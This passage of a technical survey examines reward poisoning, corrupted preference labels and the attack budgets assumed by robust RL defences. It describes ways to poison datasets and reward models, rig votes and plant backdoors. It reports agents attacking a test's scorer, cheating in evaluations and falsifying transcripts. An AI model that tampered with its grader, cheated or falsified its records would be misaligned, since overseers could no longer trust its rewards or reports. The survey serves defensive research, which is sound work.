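| 0.05 | 0.002 | 0.022 |

The budget here limits an exponential average of the errors under the reference model. A reward model's ordinary test error does not bound this average. If the overestimates are heavy-tailed, the average is infinite and the guarantee no longer holds. This is consistent with Kwa and colleagues' result that a policy can exploit such errors with almost no KL divergence from the reference model.

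### Working backwards from the attack

Norm balls and penalties do not model the attacker's goal. *Defense Against Reward Poisoning Attacks in Reinforcement Learning* (Banihashem, Singla and Radanovic, 2021) instead assumes that the attacker has made the smallest L2 change to the rewards that forces a target policy. The target policy must outscore every other deterministic policy by a margin $\varepsilon_\dagger$, where the score is the return multiplied by $1-\gamma$. There is no limit on the size of the change. The defender knows the transition probabilities and can find the target policy by solving the poisoned problem.

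An attacker who wants the smallest change stops as soon as the target policy leads by the required margin. Some of its neighbours, the policies that differ from it in one state, then trail by exactly $\varepsilon_\dagger$. These ties tell the defender where the attacker had to push. If $\psi$ is the occupancy scaled to add up to 1, the true rewards must have the form

$$R = \tilde R + \sum_{\text{ties}} k_{s,a}\,\big(\psi^{\pi^\dagger\{s;a\}} - \psi^{\pi^\dagger}\big), \qquad k_{s,a} \ge 0$$

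where $\pi^\dagger\{s;a\}$ is the neighbour that takes action $a$ in state $s$. The multipliers $k_{s,a}$ are unknown and can be arbitrarily large.

For example, suppose a single state has two actions with true rewards of 1 and 0, and the attacker wants the agent to take the second with a margin of 0.1. The smallest change lowers the first reward by 0.55 and raises the second by 0.55, so the agent sees 0.45 and 0.55. A defender who knows the margin can infer that the true rewards are $0.45 + k$ and $0.55 - k$ for some $k$ of at least 0. The attack has not changed their average, so choosing at random earns 0.5 on average whatever $k$ is, while always taking the second action earns $0.55 - k$, which could be arbitrarily low.

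The general defence selects the policy with the highest poisoned score among those whose score would not fall under any possible correction. This is a linear programme over occupancies. The defender can calculate the selected policy's poisoned score, and its true score is at least as high.

Banihashem and colleagues also bound how much the agent still loses compared with the best policy. If actions have no effect on later states, the loss in score is at most

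$$\max\Big\{\hat\Delta,\;\tfrac12\big(\Delta^{\dagger}+\varepsilon_\dagger\big)+\hat\Delta-\varepsilon_\dagger\Big\}$$

where $\Delta^\dagger$ is the loss without a defence and $\hat\Delta$ is how far the defence policy trails the target policy under the poisoned rewards. In the example this comes to $0.55 + 0.05 - 0.1 = 0.5$, which is exactly what the agent loses. The bound weakens as actions have more influence on later states. Beyond a certain point no such bound exists, and for some true rewards the defence does worse than the attacker's own policy.

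A defender rarely knows the margin, so the method also works with an upper limit on it, $\varepsilon_D$. If the target policy's smallest lead is at most $\varepsilon_D$, the method treats that lead as a sign of an attack. The table shows the results for the two-action example with a limit of 0.2.

| Situation | Rewards seen | Defence chooses | True score | Score without a defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
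| Attack with margin 0.1 | 0.45, 0.55 | at random | 0.5 | 0 |
| Attack with margin 0.3 | 0.35, 0.65 | second action | 0 | 0 |
| No attack | 0.45, 0.55 | at random | 0.5 | 0.55 |
| No attack | 0.35, 0.65 | second action | 0.65 | 0.65 |

The first and third rows look identical to the defender. Raising the limit catches more attacks but loses reward in more clean problems. With no upper limit, the defender in this example always chooses at random, even if one action really is much better. An attacker who knows the limit can evade the defence by using a larger margin. Raising the margin from 0.1 to 0.3 makes the attack only 18% larger.

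The certificate can also be false if the attacker does not make the smallest change. Suppose the attacker leaves the first reward at 1 and raises the second from 0 to 1.1. The defence still chooses at random and earns 0.5, but its calculated guarantee is 1.05.

In an experiment with four states in a row, the best policy had a true score of 0.34, the attacker's target policy scored −0.42 and the defence's policy scored 0.03, so the defence recovered about 60% of the loss. The defence also improved on the target policy in environments with 9 and 18 states whenever $\varepsilon_D$ was at least as large as the true margin. When Banihashem and colleagues added random noise to the rewards, noise added after the attack did more harm than noise added before it, because the later noise breaks the exact ties that the defence checks for. An attacker could presumably add such noise deliberately. Accepting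 approximate ties helped with noisy rewards but could lower the score when there was no noise.

### Splitting the data and voting

A defender can avoid assumptions about the attacker's goal by limiting each data point's influence. One method divides the recorded episodes into separate groups by serial number and trains one policy on each group. The policies then vote on the action in each state. A corrupted episode belongs to only one group, so it can change at most one vote, however extreme its false rewards are.

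If 38 of 50 policies vote for an action and 12 for the runner-up, the lead is 26. Each corrupted episode can reduce the lead by at most 2, by switching one vote from the action to the runner-up. The action is therefore safe against any 12 corrupted episodes, but 13 could produce a tie. COPA, a certification method for offline reinforcement learning, uses this kind of voting to certify individual actions and to compute a lower bound on the total reward. The bound is harder to obtain because a single changed action can lead to states where the votes are closer.

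The budget is a number of episodes and must be less than half the number of groups, which is a severe limit on large datasets. If an attacker controls 1% of 10,000 episodes, a guarantee requires more than 200 groups, so each policy trains on fewer than 50 episodes, and even then the vote has to be almost unanimous. Policies trained on so little data may perform poorly even without an attack, or may disagree, which shrinks the lead and weakens the certificate.

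Voting among separately trained policies protects against backdoors, unlike methods that average the rewards for each action. If 12 poisoned episodes contain a trigger, at most 12 policies learn to respond to it. But Souly and colleagues planted backdoors with 250 documents, and guaranteeing protection against that many would require more than 500 separately trained language models. Voting is more practical for a small reward model trained on preference pairs than for pretraining.

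### Losses that no learner can avoid

When an attacker controls a fixed share of the data, more data does not remove the uncertainty. Suppose an offline dataset has 1,000 records for each of two actions in a single state, and every reward is 1 (success) or 0 (failure). The first action's true success rate is 55% and the second's is 45%. An attacker who can alter 5% of the records changes 50 of the first action's successes to failures and 50 of the second's failures to successes. Both actions now appear to succeed half the time.

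The learner would receive the same data if the true rates were swapped, so whatever it does, it loses at least 0.05 per step in one of the two cases, or 0.5 in total with γ = 0.9. A dataset a hundred times larger leads to the same loss if the attacker still controls 5% of it.

This error floor depends on coverage as well as on the corrupted share. If only 100 of the 2,000 records concern each action, the same 100 changes can make true rates of 100% and 0% both look like 50%, which raises the unavoidable loss tenfold, to 5. A corruption-robust offline learner therefore has reason to avoid actions with few records, even if their observed rewards are high. With an L2 budget on the individual records, the dual-norm calculation gives a worst-case loss of $\Delta\sqrt{\sum d^2/n}$, where $n$ is the number of records for each pair, so visits to pairs with few records raise the loss most.

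Trimming extreme rewards, as in Maity and Mitra's robust Q-learning, would not help here, because every false reward is an ordinary 0 or 1.

Corrupted preference labels also limit how accurately a reward function can be learned. Suppose that 90% of the labels on a type of comparison favour one answer, and that an attacker may have flipped 5% of them. The true share could be anywhere from 85% to 95%, which under the Bradley-Terry model puts the reward difference between 1.7 and 2.9. Collecting more labels would not narrow this range if the attacker could still flip 5% of them. If the attacker can flip 5% of the whole dataset and this type makes up a tenth of it, half of the labels on this type could be false. The true share could then be as low as 40%, so the labels would not establish which answer people prefer.

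A learner can reduce the effect of isolated flipped labels by assuming, as Christiano and colleagues do, that raters answer at random 10% of the time. In ordinary training, a false label has the largest effect when the model is most certain that the label is wrong. The 10% assumption reduces the size of the loss gradient with respect to the predicted reward difference from 0.95 to 0.45 for a label that the model gives a 5% chance of being true, and from almost 1 to 0.02 for a label that it gives a 0.1% chance.

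The allowance does not help when an attacker corrupts enough labels to offset the honest ones. In the refusal example from the discussion of corrupted labels, 4,000 flips among 10,000 pairs still leave the model favouring neither response. If the raters never answer at random, the allowance also makes the model overstate their preferences. For example, when 90% of labels favour refusal, the model's estimate is 94%.

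Algorithms with provable protection can have far more regret in practice than the theoretical minimum. *Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks* (Sasnauskas, Yalın and Radanović, 2026) compares algorithms on bandit problems, which have a single state and a set of actions called arms. One algorithm, for arms with linear rewards, has a proven guarantee under corrupted rewards. With the settings that the theorem suggests, its regret over an episode was 111 without any attack, compared with 3.5 for the ordinary version. Under attacks on 40% of the steps, its regret was still above 100, while the ordinary version's was about 35. Less cautious settings reduced its regret without an attack to 2.9, but it then did no better than the ordinary version under attack.

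### Training against simulated attackers

Sasnauskas and colleagues propose a defence that learns how to handle corrupted rewards. It starts from the Decision-Pretrained Transformer (DPT), a network that predicts the best next action from the history of its own actions and rewards. The DPT's weights stay fixed during use, so it learns about a new task only from that history. An attacker can therefore mislead it after training by falsifying rewards in the history.

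AT-DPT trains a network on 200 tasks at once, with a separate attacker for each. The attackers learn to reduce the true reward, while the network learns to predict the best action from the corrupted history. At each step, a false reward appears with probability ε. The combined L2 norm of the changes to all the arms' rewards is at most about $B$, because the attackers are penalised for exceeding it.

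The main tests used five arms with average rewards between 0 and 1, episodes of 500 steps, ε = 0.4 and $B$ = 3. This budget is very large because it lets an attacker move the arms' long-run averages by a combined 1.2. The table shows the regret per episode, which would be about 167 if arms were chosen at random.

| Learner | No attack | Attacker trained against this type of learner | Random attack |
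|---|---|---|---|
| Thompson sampling, a standard method | 8.7 | 94.3 | 34.2 |
| Method that trims extreme rewards | 15.8 | 82.5 | 31.8 |
| DPT without adversarial training | 11.5 | 59.4 | 37.2 |
| AT-DPT | 13.0 | 24.2 | 38.7 |

AT-DPT resists trained attackers much better than the other methods, but performs slightly worse when there is no attack. Sasnauskas and colleagues suggest that prior information about the kinds of task it will face helps it discount implausible rewards. It can also use more than each arm's average reward, because 60% of the rewards are genuine and so form the larger cluster for each arm.

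Under the same size limit, the random attack did more damage to AT-DPT than the attacker trained to defeat it. The trained attacker had therefore not found the worst attack within that limit, and 24.2 is not a worst-case figure. There is no proof that the training reaches a stable solution in which neither side can improve.

An attacker that adapts to the history raised AT-DPT's regret to 88. Training against adaptive attackers reduced this to 37, but regret without an attack rose from about 14 to 21. Increasing the budget of trained attackers had a smaller effect. After training at $B$ = 1, AT-DPT's regret was 29 against trained attackers with the same budget and 35 against those with $B$ = 5, although a random attack at $B$ = 5 raised it to 70. Tamber and colleagues found a similar pattern in reward models, where training against some kinds of edit gave little protection against others.

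In a grid world with two goals, AT-DPT earned a reward of 242 under an attack trained against it, while DPT without adversarial training earned 144 under its own attacker. Without an attack, the defence lowered the reward from 307 to 267. The method also requires demonstrations of the best action in each training task. In the bandit tasks, replacing 30% of those demonstrations with the second-best arm doubled the regret without an attack, from 13 to 26.

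### Attacks that leave the task solvable

The effectiveness of adversarial training also depends on the strength of the training attacks. The agent learns little that is new from weak attacks, and it has nothing to learn from very strong ones because no policy can succeed against them. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Schott, Gherbi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent crossing a narrow bridge. The agent can recover from almost any false observation in open terrain, but even a moderate one can be fatal on the bridge, so no single perturbation size suits both places.

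Their budget limits the harm instead of the size. For each state and action, take the best achievable value without an attack and the best achievable value under the worst attack in some large set. An attack is α-reward-preserving if an agent adapted to it could still achieve

$$Q_{\text{attack}}(s,a) \;\ge\; Q_{\text{worst}}(s,a) + \alpha\,\big[Q_{\text{clean}}(s,a) - Q_{\text{worst}}(s,a)\big]$$

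If the clean value is 100, the worst-case value is 20 and α is 0.6, the attack must leave a value of at least 68 achievable. These attacks alter the agent's observations or the environment's transitions, not the rewards. "Reward-preserving" refers to the return that remains achievable.

The choice of α determines how much the agent learns to avoid risk. Suppose a second route has a clean value of 90, 10 less than the first. If the attacks reduce value as much as the definition allows, the agent switches to the second route when its worst-case value exceeds that of the first by more than $\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}$ times the difference in their clean values. At α = 0.6 this margin is 15, so the second route needs a worst-case value above 35. At α = 0.3, the threshold is about 24. If the large set contains attacks that reduce every value to the same minimum, all routes have the same worst case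 and the agent never switches. It can then learn to recover from disturbances but not to choose safer routes.

In practice, the exact values are unknown, so Schott and colleagues train a network to predict the return at each perturbation size and find the largest size that still meets the condition. They then draw the size of each attack at random, usually below that limit but occasionally above it so that the network also trains on stronger attacks. They tested this on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, with observation perturbations bounded in L2 norm. Agents trained at one fixed size did well against attacks of that size but not against much smaller or larger ones. Training with sizes drawn uniformly from a fixed range gave broader protection. Their method with α = 0.6 did better than both across the range of attacks tested, and it also beat uniformly drawn sizes when there was no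 attack.

The evidence comes from one robot and three training runs per setting, and the method provides no certificate because the predicted returns may be wrong. The definition could still be useful for changes to rewards, because a limit on the share of achievable return adjusts to the scale of the task, unlike a fixed Δ. The definition would make sense for choosing attacks to use in training, but a real attacker has no reason to leave the task solvable.

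## Do these budgets describe real poisoning and tampering?

The practical value of a bound or certificate depends on whether the people or systems that might corrupt a reward face the limits that its budget assumes. The case for a norm-bounded attacker rests on four claims:

- Small changes escape detection and large ones do not.
- Attackers want to keep their changes small.
- Attackers know the learner and the environment.
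- A defence that withstands the worst attack in the norm ball also withstands every weaker attacker.

In 2018, Gilmer and colleagues compared similar reasoning with real security problems. They studied altered inputs to trained classifiers, so applying each of their objections to poisoned rewards requires a separate argument.

### Detection

Gilmer and colleagues looked for a product or service where an attacker would need to make changes that people cannot notice, and found none. They grouped attackers by which inputs each attacker is free to produce. The first two columns below follow their scheme, and the third adds a counterpart for rewards.

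| What the attacker may produce | Example for classifiers | Counterpart for rewards |
|---|---|---|
| A change nobody can notice | none found | a false sensor reading within the sensor's known error |
| Any change that keeps the content | a pirated boxing match, cropped to evade a copyright filter | a flipped label on a pair of answers whose text stays the same |
| Anything that looks genuine | a disguise that guards accept | a new preference pair that an honest rater might have written |
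| Anything that carries a payload | spam that still delivers its advertisement | a poisoned pair that must contain a trigger phrase |
| Anything at all | unlocking a stolen phone | altered grading code that nobody reviews |

People who review a preference dataset usually haven't seen the true labels, so they can't measure how far the dataset's labels are from them. To pass review, a false label only has to be one that an honest rater might have given.

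Some attacks do use small changes, but for another reason. *The Alignment Illusion* (Duan, Yao and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack on image generators in which the attacker submits pairs of images for annotators to compare. One image in each pair looks good and fits the prompt, but the network inside the reward model represents it much like an image of something else. Annotators honestly prefer it, and the reward model learns to favour the hidden concept. The altered image stays close to an ordinary base image, which the attacker also made and the annotators never see. That closeness matters only because it helps the altered image look good.

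A size limit is easier to justify where software checks numerical rewards. But if the monitor only rejects values outside the range from 0 to 1, an attacker has no reason to use less than the full range. The monitor therefore justifies only a budget of Δ = 1, for which the regret bound is vacuous. Gilmer and colleagues accept that subtle changes can help an attacker deny the attack or continue it for longer. An attacker who prefers subtle changes can still make a large one if a small one fails.

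### Effort

Gilmer and colleagues point out that an attacker who wants self-driving cars to miss a stop sign would find it easier to knock the sign over than to design stickers that make a vision system misread it. Knocking it over requires no knowledge of machine learning and works from every angle.

A larger change to a reward doesn't necessarily take an attacker more effort. The hard part is often getting access to a record. After that, changing its reward by 1 takes no more work than changing it by 0.01. The effort in such cases depends on how many records the attacker changes, but the L2 norm in the attack of Ma and colleagues favours many small changes over a few large ones.

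The difficulty of making changes can still justify a budget if someone has checked how difficult they are. Gilmer and colleagues accept the limit that earlier work on spam filters placed on the number of changes, because that work gave a realistic reason for it. They add that an imperfect malware detector can be useful if it relies on features that are hard for an attacker to alter. The reward-poisoning defence of Banihashem and colleagues needs such a justification more than most, because its guarantee can be false when the attacker does not make the smallest possible change.

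### Knowledge

*Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) assumes an attacker who knows the training data, the architecture, the training settings and the model's parameters at every step. Few outsiders know this much about a commercial model. According to *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025), researchers don't either. They can often only query the finished model, and even models with public weights come with little information about their training data.

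Assuming that the attacker has full knowledge does not weaken a certificate, since a guarantee against an attacker who knows everything also covers one who knows less. The assumption matters more for a demonstrated attack, because an attack that works only with full knowledge shows that a weakness exists but gives little evidence about who could exploit it.

Real attackers fall between these extremes. When honest annotators supply the labels, Duan and colleagues' attack requires knowledge of the reward model's design and the weights of its image encoder. Developers often take the encoder from a public model such as CLIP, so an attacker could plausibly have those weights. When the attacker also chooses the labels, the attack requires no access to either model.

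### Attackers outside the ball

A worst-case guarantee covers weaker attackers only if their changes also lie inside the ball. Gilmer and colleagues tested the defence of Mądry and colleagues on images of handwritten digits. Nobody had yet broken the defence on these images with L∞ changes of up to 0.3. Gilmer and colleagues changed only background pixels, by any amount, and left the digits easy to read. The defended network failed every time. Drawing a random line across the image also fooled the network, after a median of six attempts.

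In a "test set attack", the attacker changes nothing and waits for the model to make an ordinary mistake. A defence that raises the ordinary error rate makes this attack easier. Similarly, a policy can find an existing flaw in a reward model without using any of the perturbation budget. A reward model that tolerates poisoned labels but is less accurate on clean ones may therefore give the policy more to exploit.

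Ian Goodfellow, one of the paper's authors, disagreed with part of this argument. He held that ordinary test sets do not represent conditions with an attacker present, because attackers look for errors that are easy to find and repeatable. In one comparison in the paper, a robustly trained classifier was the better choice only if attackers were present at least 7.1% of the time. The same calculation applies to the robust learners described earlier, many of which gave up some reward when there was no attack.

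Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, give a narrower defense of norm balls. For image classifiers, they regard robustness inside the ball as a way to compare methods and as necessary, but not sufficient, for real security. The same holds for rewards, because a learner that fails when each reward changes by 0.01 will also fail against someone who can make larger changes.

### Why language models have no natural ball

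The norm ball for images relied on the picture keeping its correct label. Rando and colleagues argue that language models offer no similar bound, because a harmful answer is harmful whatever the prompt was. They see further problems with poisoning research:

- Attackers may want complex behaviour, such as spreading misinformation, which is hard to define formally.
- Training has several stages, and a later stage can overwrite what an earlier one taught.
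- Training a leading model twice, with and without the poisoned data, can cost millions of dollars.

Reward poisoning is closer to the language-model case than to the image case, because its harm lies in what the system learns to do.

Rando and colleagues also present the opposing view that the field has become harder because it has moved from toy problems to real ones. They accept that showing an attack on a loosely defined problem can be valuable when the potential harm is clear. But for scientific progress they prefer small, exactly defined problems, and they doubt that researchers who cannot solve those will solve the broader ones. By their reasoning, a sup-norm budget on rewards is a good exercise, but a developer needs other evidence about the attackers a particular system faces.

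### Who can change what

Rewards and preference labels reach a learner through several channels. *FRAME* (2025), a framework for assessing risks to machine-learning systems, lists control of the training data, control of the labels and feedback from the model as separate kinds of access. The budgets in this table are based on what someone with access to each channel could change.

| Channel | What an attacker could change | What limits the attacker | Budget that fits |
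|---|---|---|---|
| Paid annotators | their own labels, and sometimes the items for comparison | number of accounts, questions with known answers, trust scores | number of labels, with a cap per account |
| User ratings | ratings, and the prompts behind them | number of accounts, bot detection | number of ratings or accounts |
| Public preference datasets | whole records | maintainers' review, filters | number of added or replaced records |
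| Scraped web pages | anything on pages they control | money, moderators, filters | number of pages, with no limit on each change |
| AI-generated labels | the answers that the AI judge reads, or the judge itself | access to the judge, human spot checks | share of comparisons affected, or none if the attacker controls the judge |
| Grading code | every reward | permissions, code review, logs | none based on size |

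Duan and colleagues surveyed 14 text-to-image models released since mid-2023 to find out whether their attack could matter in practice. They could not tell whether four of the models, including Google's Gemini 3 Pro Image and OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5, used RLHF. Among the other ten, none of the five released up to May 2025 had reported using it, and all five released since August 2025 had. The survey supports the claim that RLHF has become common in image generation, but it does not show that an attacker can become one of the annotators who supply the preferences. Duan and colleagues call this access "a stated premise of our threat model, not a verifiable fact".

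Their success rates of up to 96.88% therefore measure what happens after the poisoned pairs are in the dataset. To get them there, an attacker must pass the platform's checks, such as questions with known answers and a trust score for each annotator. Duan and colleagues argue that their images pass these checks by design, because honest annotators prefer them. They expect the pairs to pass filters as well, since the filters select for clear preferences, good text and variety. Preference datasets are also small, so an attacker has room for only a few poisoned pairs.

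Known-answer questions limit how many labels an annotator can falsify without being detected. Suppose each annotator labels 200 pairs, including 10 hidden known-answer checks. An honest annotator who errs 10% of the time fails one check on average. An attacker who falsifies 20 labels at random and answers the rest correctly also fails one on average, so the platform cannot tell the two apart from these checks. An attacker who falsifies 100 labels fails about five and stands out. The checks don't catch an attacker who falsifies labels only on a topic that none of them covers.

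Some developers train models on users' upvotes and downvotes. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) shows that a single user without special access can change a model's behaviour for everyone by rating its answers. Because the answers vary at random, the user can keep prompting the model until a false one appears, then upvote it. The attack taught models false facts, biased them towards insecure code and planted false financial news. The paper does not show that anyone has done this to a public chatbot. The user picks the prompt as well as the rating, so the attack resembles adding pairs more than flipping labels.

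Researchers have studied false votes most closely on Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks language models by letting visitors vote between two answers. These votes are the same kind of data as preference labels, though they are used to rank models rather than train a reward model. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025) simulated attacks on about 1.7 million past votes for 129 models, and found that adding hundreds of votes, less than 0.06% of that total, could improve a model's rank.

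*Leaderboard Hacking* (2026) considers manipulation feasible on rankings with about 100,000 votes, such as those for code and search. It expects an attacker to need more votes on the main text ranking, which has over 5 million, but finds that security does not grow exponentially with the size of the ranking. This is consistent with the earlier result that the number of label flips needed for a general change in behaviour grows in proportion to the size of the dataset.

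Anyone who contributes to a public preference dataset can write entire records. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* treats this case separately from small changes to existing records, and lets the attacker replace up to $n$ records with anything. It also assumes that each replacement takes the original's place in the training order, which may not be true when a contributor adds new records.

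A count of falsified records also leaves out the work of choosing which ones to falsify. *Pick Your Poison* (2026) treats the choice of poisoned fine-tuning examples as an optimisation problem. The search took a modest amount of compute, about 76 GPU-hours on one small benchmark.

In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) studied how an attacker could get false data into a training set, which most earlier work had simply assumed was possible. Many image datasets are lists of web addresses with captions, and each user downloads the images separately. When a website's domain name expires, anyone can buy it and serve different images from the same addresses. For $60, an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M, or about 40,000.

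This attacker can replace an image completely but cannot change its caption, which the dataset's maintainers have already stored. No single norm describes both limits, because the budget is zero for captions and unlimited for the images the attacker controls. The number of those images depends on the price of domains. To test whether replacing images was enough to poison a model, Carlini and colleagues poisoned 1,000 images in a local copy of LAION-400M, or 0.00025% of the dataset, and trained a model on it. The attack made the model misclassify a chosen image 60% of the time. A version that made a safety filter flag a harmless image worked more than 90% of the time.

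For datasets built from Wikipedia, the attacker is limited mainly by time. Moderators usually revert malicious edits within minutes, but a false edit can persist in a saved copy of the site made before the revert. The defences also limit the attacker's access and timing. Maintainers can publish a cryptographic fingerprint of each image so that users notice a replacement, or wait before adding new edits to a saved copy. Six of the ten datasets in the study adopted the recommended fingerprint checks. These checks also reject harmless changes, such as a website resizing its pictures.

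When one AI judge replaces many human annotators, the labelling errors are not independent. Suppose 5% of 10,000 comparisons contain a phrase that the judge wrongly favours. The judge gets all 500 wrong in the same direction, whereas 500 careless human errors would partly cancel out. An attacker who can only submit answers has to find such a phrase, and the budget is the number of answers submitted, but one who controls the judge can set every label. Duan and colleagues did not test whether AI judges prefer their altered images. Rando and colleagues say a defence that resembles the judge evaluating it can look better than it is, because both may miss the same failures.

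In programming tasks, the reward often comes from code that runs tests and returns 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. Someone who can alter that code can swap all passes and failures and still produce only valid rewards. A range check would not detect the swap, and a robust average would not correct it because there may be no genuine rewards left. Permissions and code review determine whether the attack happens, and logs and independent tests determine how long it lasts.

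### Attempts and confirmed manipulation

Most of this evidence shows that an attack is possible. The vote-rigging study used a simulation, and Carlini and colleagues poisoned only their own copy of the data. They also bought expired domains, but served error messages instead of false images and counted the visitors. Over six months, they identified more than 800 downloads that a real attacker could have poisoned.

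They also looked for signs that someone had already used the method. In the CC3M dataset, for which they had the original images, one domain had changed both its owner and its images, and it belonged to a reseller that showed advertisements. They found no suspicious case in LAION-400M, where they had only numerical summaries of the original images to compare. This is limited evidence that nobody had used the method, since the search covered only two datasets and took place before the method was public.

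People have manipulated ratings outside AI training. *Will prediction markets turn your platform into a bot target*, from the bot-protection company Castle, describes fake Spotify streams that affected a betting market on song rankings. Spotify detected and corrected the streams only after the market had settled. The fake streams had to remain uncorrected until then, and their number mattered only as far as it changed the ranking.

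Attempts to poison AI systems are harder to interpret. According to ExecutiveGov's *Securing Defense AI Against Data Manipulation*, a pro-Russian network of websites called Pravda has tried to make AI models repeat its propaganda, and popular chatbots have cited its pages. A chatbot can cite a page it found by searching the web while answering, so the citations do not prove that the pages altered any model's training. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* describes activists who post misleading material for AI companies to collect. It notes that the companies' data filtering makes this attack difficult, and it gives no confirmed case of a damaged commercial model.

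*Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta* reports on a study from Cohere, Stanford, MIT and other institutions, which concluded that large developers manipulate Chatbot Arena's ranking to make their products look better. The allegation is about a public ranking and doesn't cover false votes in reward data.

None of these works documents a confirmed attack on the rewards or preference labels of a production model, so the budgets in this field come from assumptions about attackers rather than records of real attacks. The lack of confirmed cases is weak reassurance, because developers rarely publish their training data and a good backdoor does not show up in ordinary tests.

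### Tampering by the system in training

An agent can also corrupt its own reward. If it can write to its grader, or to the files the grader reads, it can get a high score without doing the task. The false reward can take any value the grader can return, so a sup-norm budget has to cover the full range of rewards.

Capping that range deters tampering only when the agent can already get high reward honestly. Suppose γ = 0.99 and tampering takes ten steps without reward, after which the agent gets the maximum reward of 1 at every step. The discounted return from tampering is then $0.99^{10} \times 100 \approx 90$. An agent that can get 1 per step honestly has a return of 100, so it has no reason to tamper. An agent that can get only 0.5 per step has a return of 50, and one with an impossible task gets nothing, so both do better by tampering. Without the cap, tampering could yield a higher return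 than any honest work.

Fraction budgets fail for a different reason, which is that the system being trained determines the corrupted fraction. Suppose a language model tampers in 0.01% of its attempts before RLHF, and each tampering attempt scores 1 while each honest attempt scores 0.2. At the optimum of the RLHF objective, the model tampers in 23% of attempts if the KL penalty weight β is 0.1, and in 99.9% if β is 0.05. A developer who relied on the fraction measured before RLHF would greatly underestimate the corruption.

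In the best-documented recent case of agents working against a grader, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, while taking a cybersecurity test in July 2026. The research organisation METR investigated the agents' messages and reasoning. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes that the agents seemed to attack mainly to understand how the test's scorer worked, and less to steal answers. Many of the agents had been given impossible tasks by mistake, so they could not pass honestly. The agents had found no general way to fool the scorer by July 13, when the period under investigation ended.

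This incident is evidence that capable agents may look for weaknesses in a grader, but not that false rewards entered anyone's training. METR did not investigate how the behaviour arose in training or the earlier training incidents that OpenAI had described. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants future investigations to examine whether particular training runs reinforced such behaviour.

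METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)* (2026) also found cheating in at least 16% of successful test runs on tasks that take people eight hours or more. If similar runs occurred in training and the grader accepted them, training would reward the system for cheating. Evaluation results cannot establish how often this happens.

### What a better-fitting budget would count

For votes and labels, a better budget would start from what the attacker has to pay for. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) gives the cost of an attack with $N$ votes or other actions as

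$$\lceil N/m \rceil\, c_{\text{account}} + N\, c_{\text{action}} + c_{\text{detector}}$$

where $m$ is the number of actions each account can make. The last term is the one-off cost of software that recognises which model wrote an anonymous answer. The paper estimates it at $440, which is most of the total when a website has no defences. Suppose an account costs $5 and allows 20 votes, and each vote costs one cent. An attack with 500 votes then costs $570. If the website makes accounts ten times as expensive, the cost rises to about $1,700. A limit on the size of each vote would have changed nothing.

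Another limit on the attacker is how many false labels the platform's checks would miss. In the earlier refusal example, an attacker had to flip 4,000 of 10,000 labels to make the model refuse only half the time. If 50 accounts each supply 200 labels, and an attacker can falsify 20 per account without standing out, even controlling every account would allow at most 1,000 flips. The triggered attack in the same example needed only 44 added pairs. An annotator who can submit new pairs could add all 44 from one account, and no known-answer question would contain the trigger. A budget therefore has to specify which prompts the checks cover as well as how many labels they protect.

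Budgets could also be measured in computation. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) measures attacks on finished language models by the number of arithmetic operations each attack needs. It notes that this measure leaves out practical limits such as memory and delays, and suggests that future work compare the value of a successful attack with its cost. That comparison is easiest when the gain is money, as in the betting market on Spotify rankings. It is harder for a state that wants to spread propaganda or an activist who wants to damage a product.

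None of these costs apply to a system that tampers with its own grader, since it needs no accounts and its developer pays for the computing power. A budget for this case could count the tampered attempts that occur before someone notices. Suppose an independent process regrades a random 1% of attempts and stops training at the first mismatch. The chance that $k$ tampered attempts all go unnoticed is $0.99^k$, which is 37% for 100 attempts and 0.7% for 500. On average, the process catches the tampering after about 100 tampered attempts, regardless of the size of the false rewards.

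This estimate assumes the system cannot alter the records the second process reads. In METR's investigation, about 7% of the transcripts contained some falsified actions or outputs, all in small tests. A developer would therefore have to keep the records where the system cannot alter them, and know whether 100 tampered attempts are enough to teach the system to tamper.
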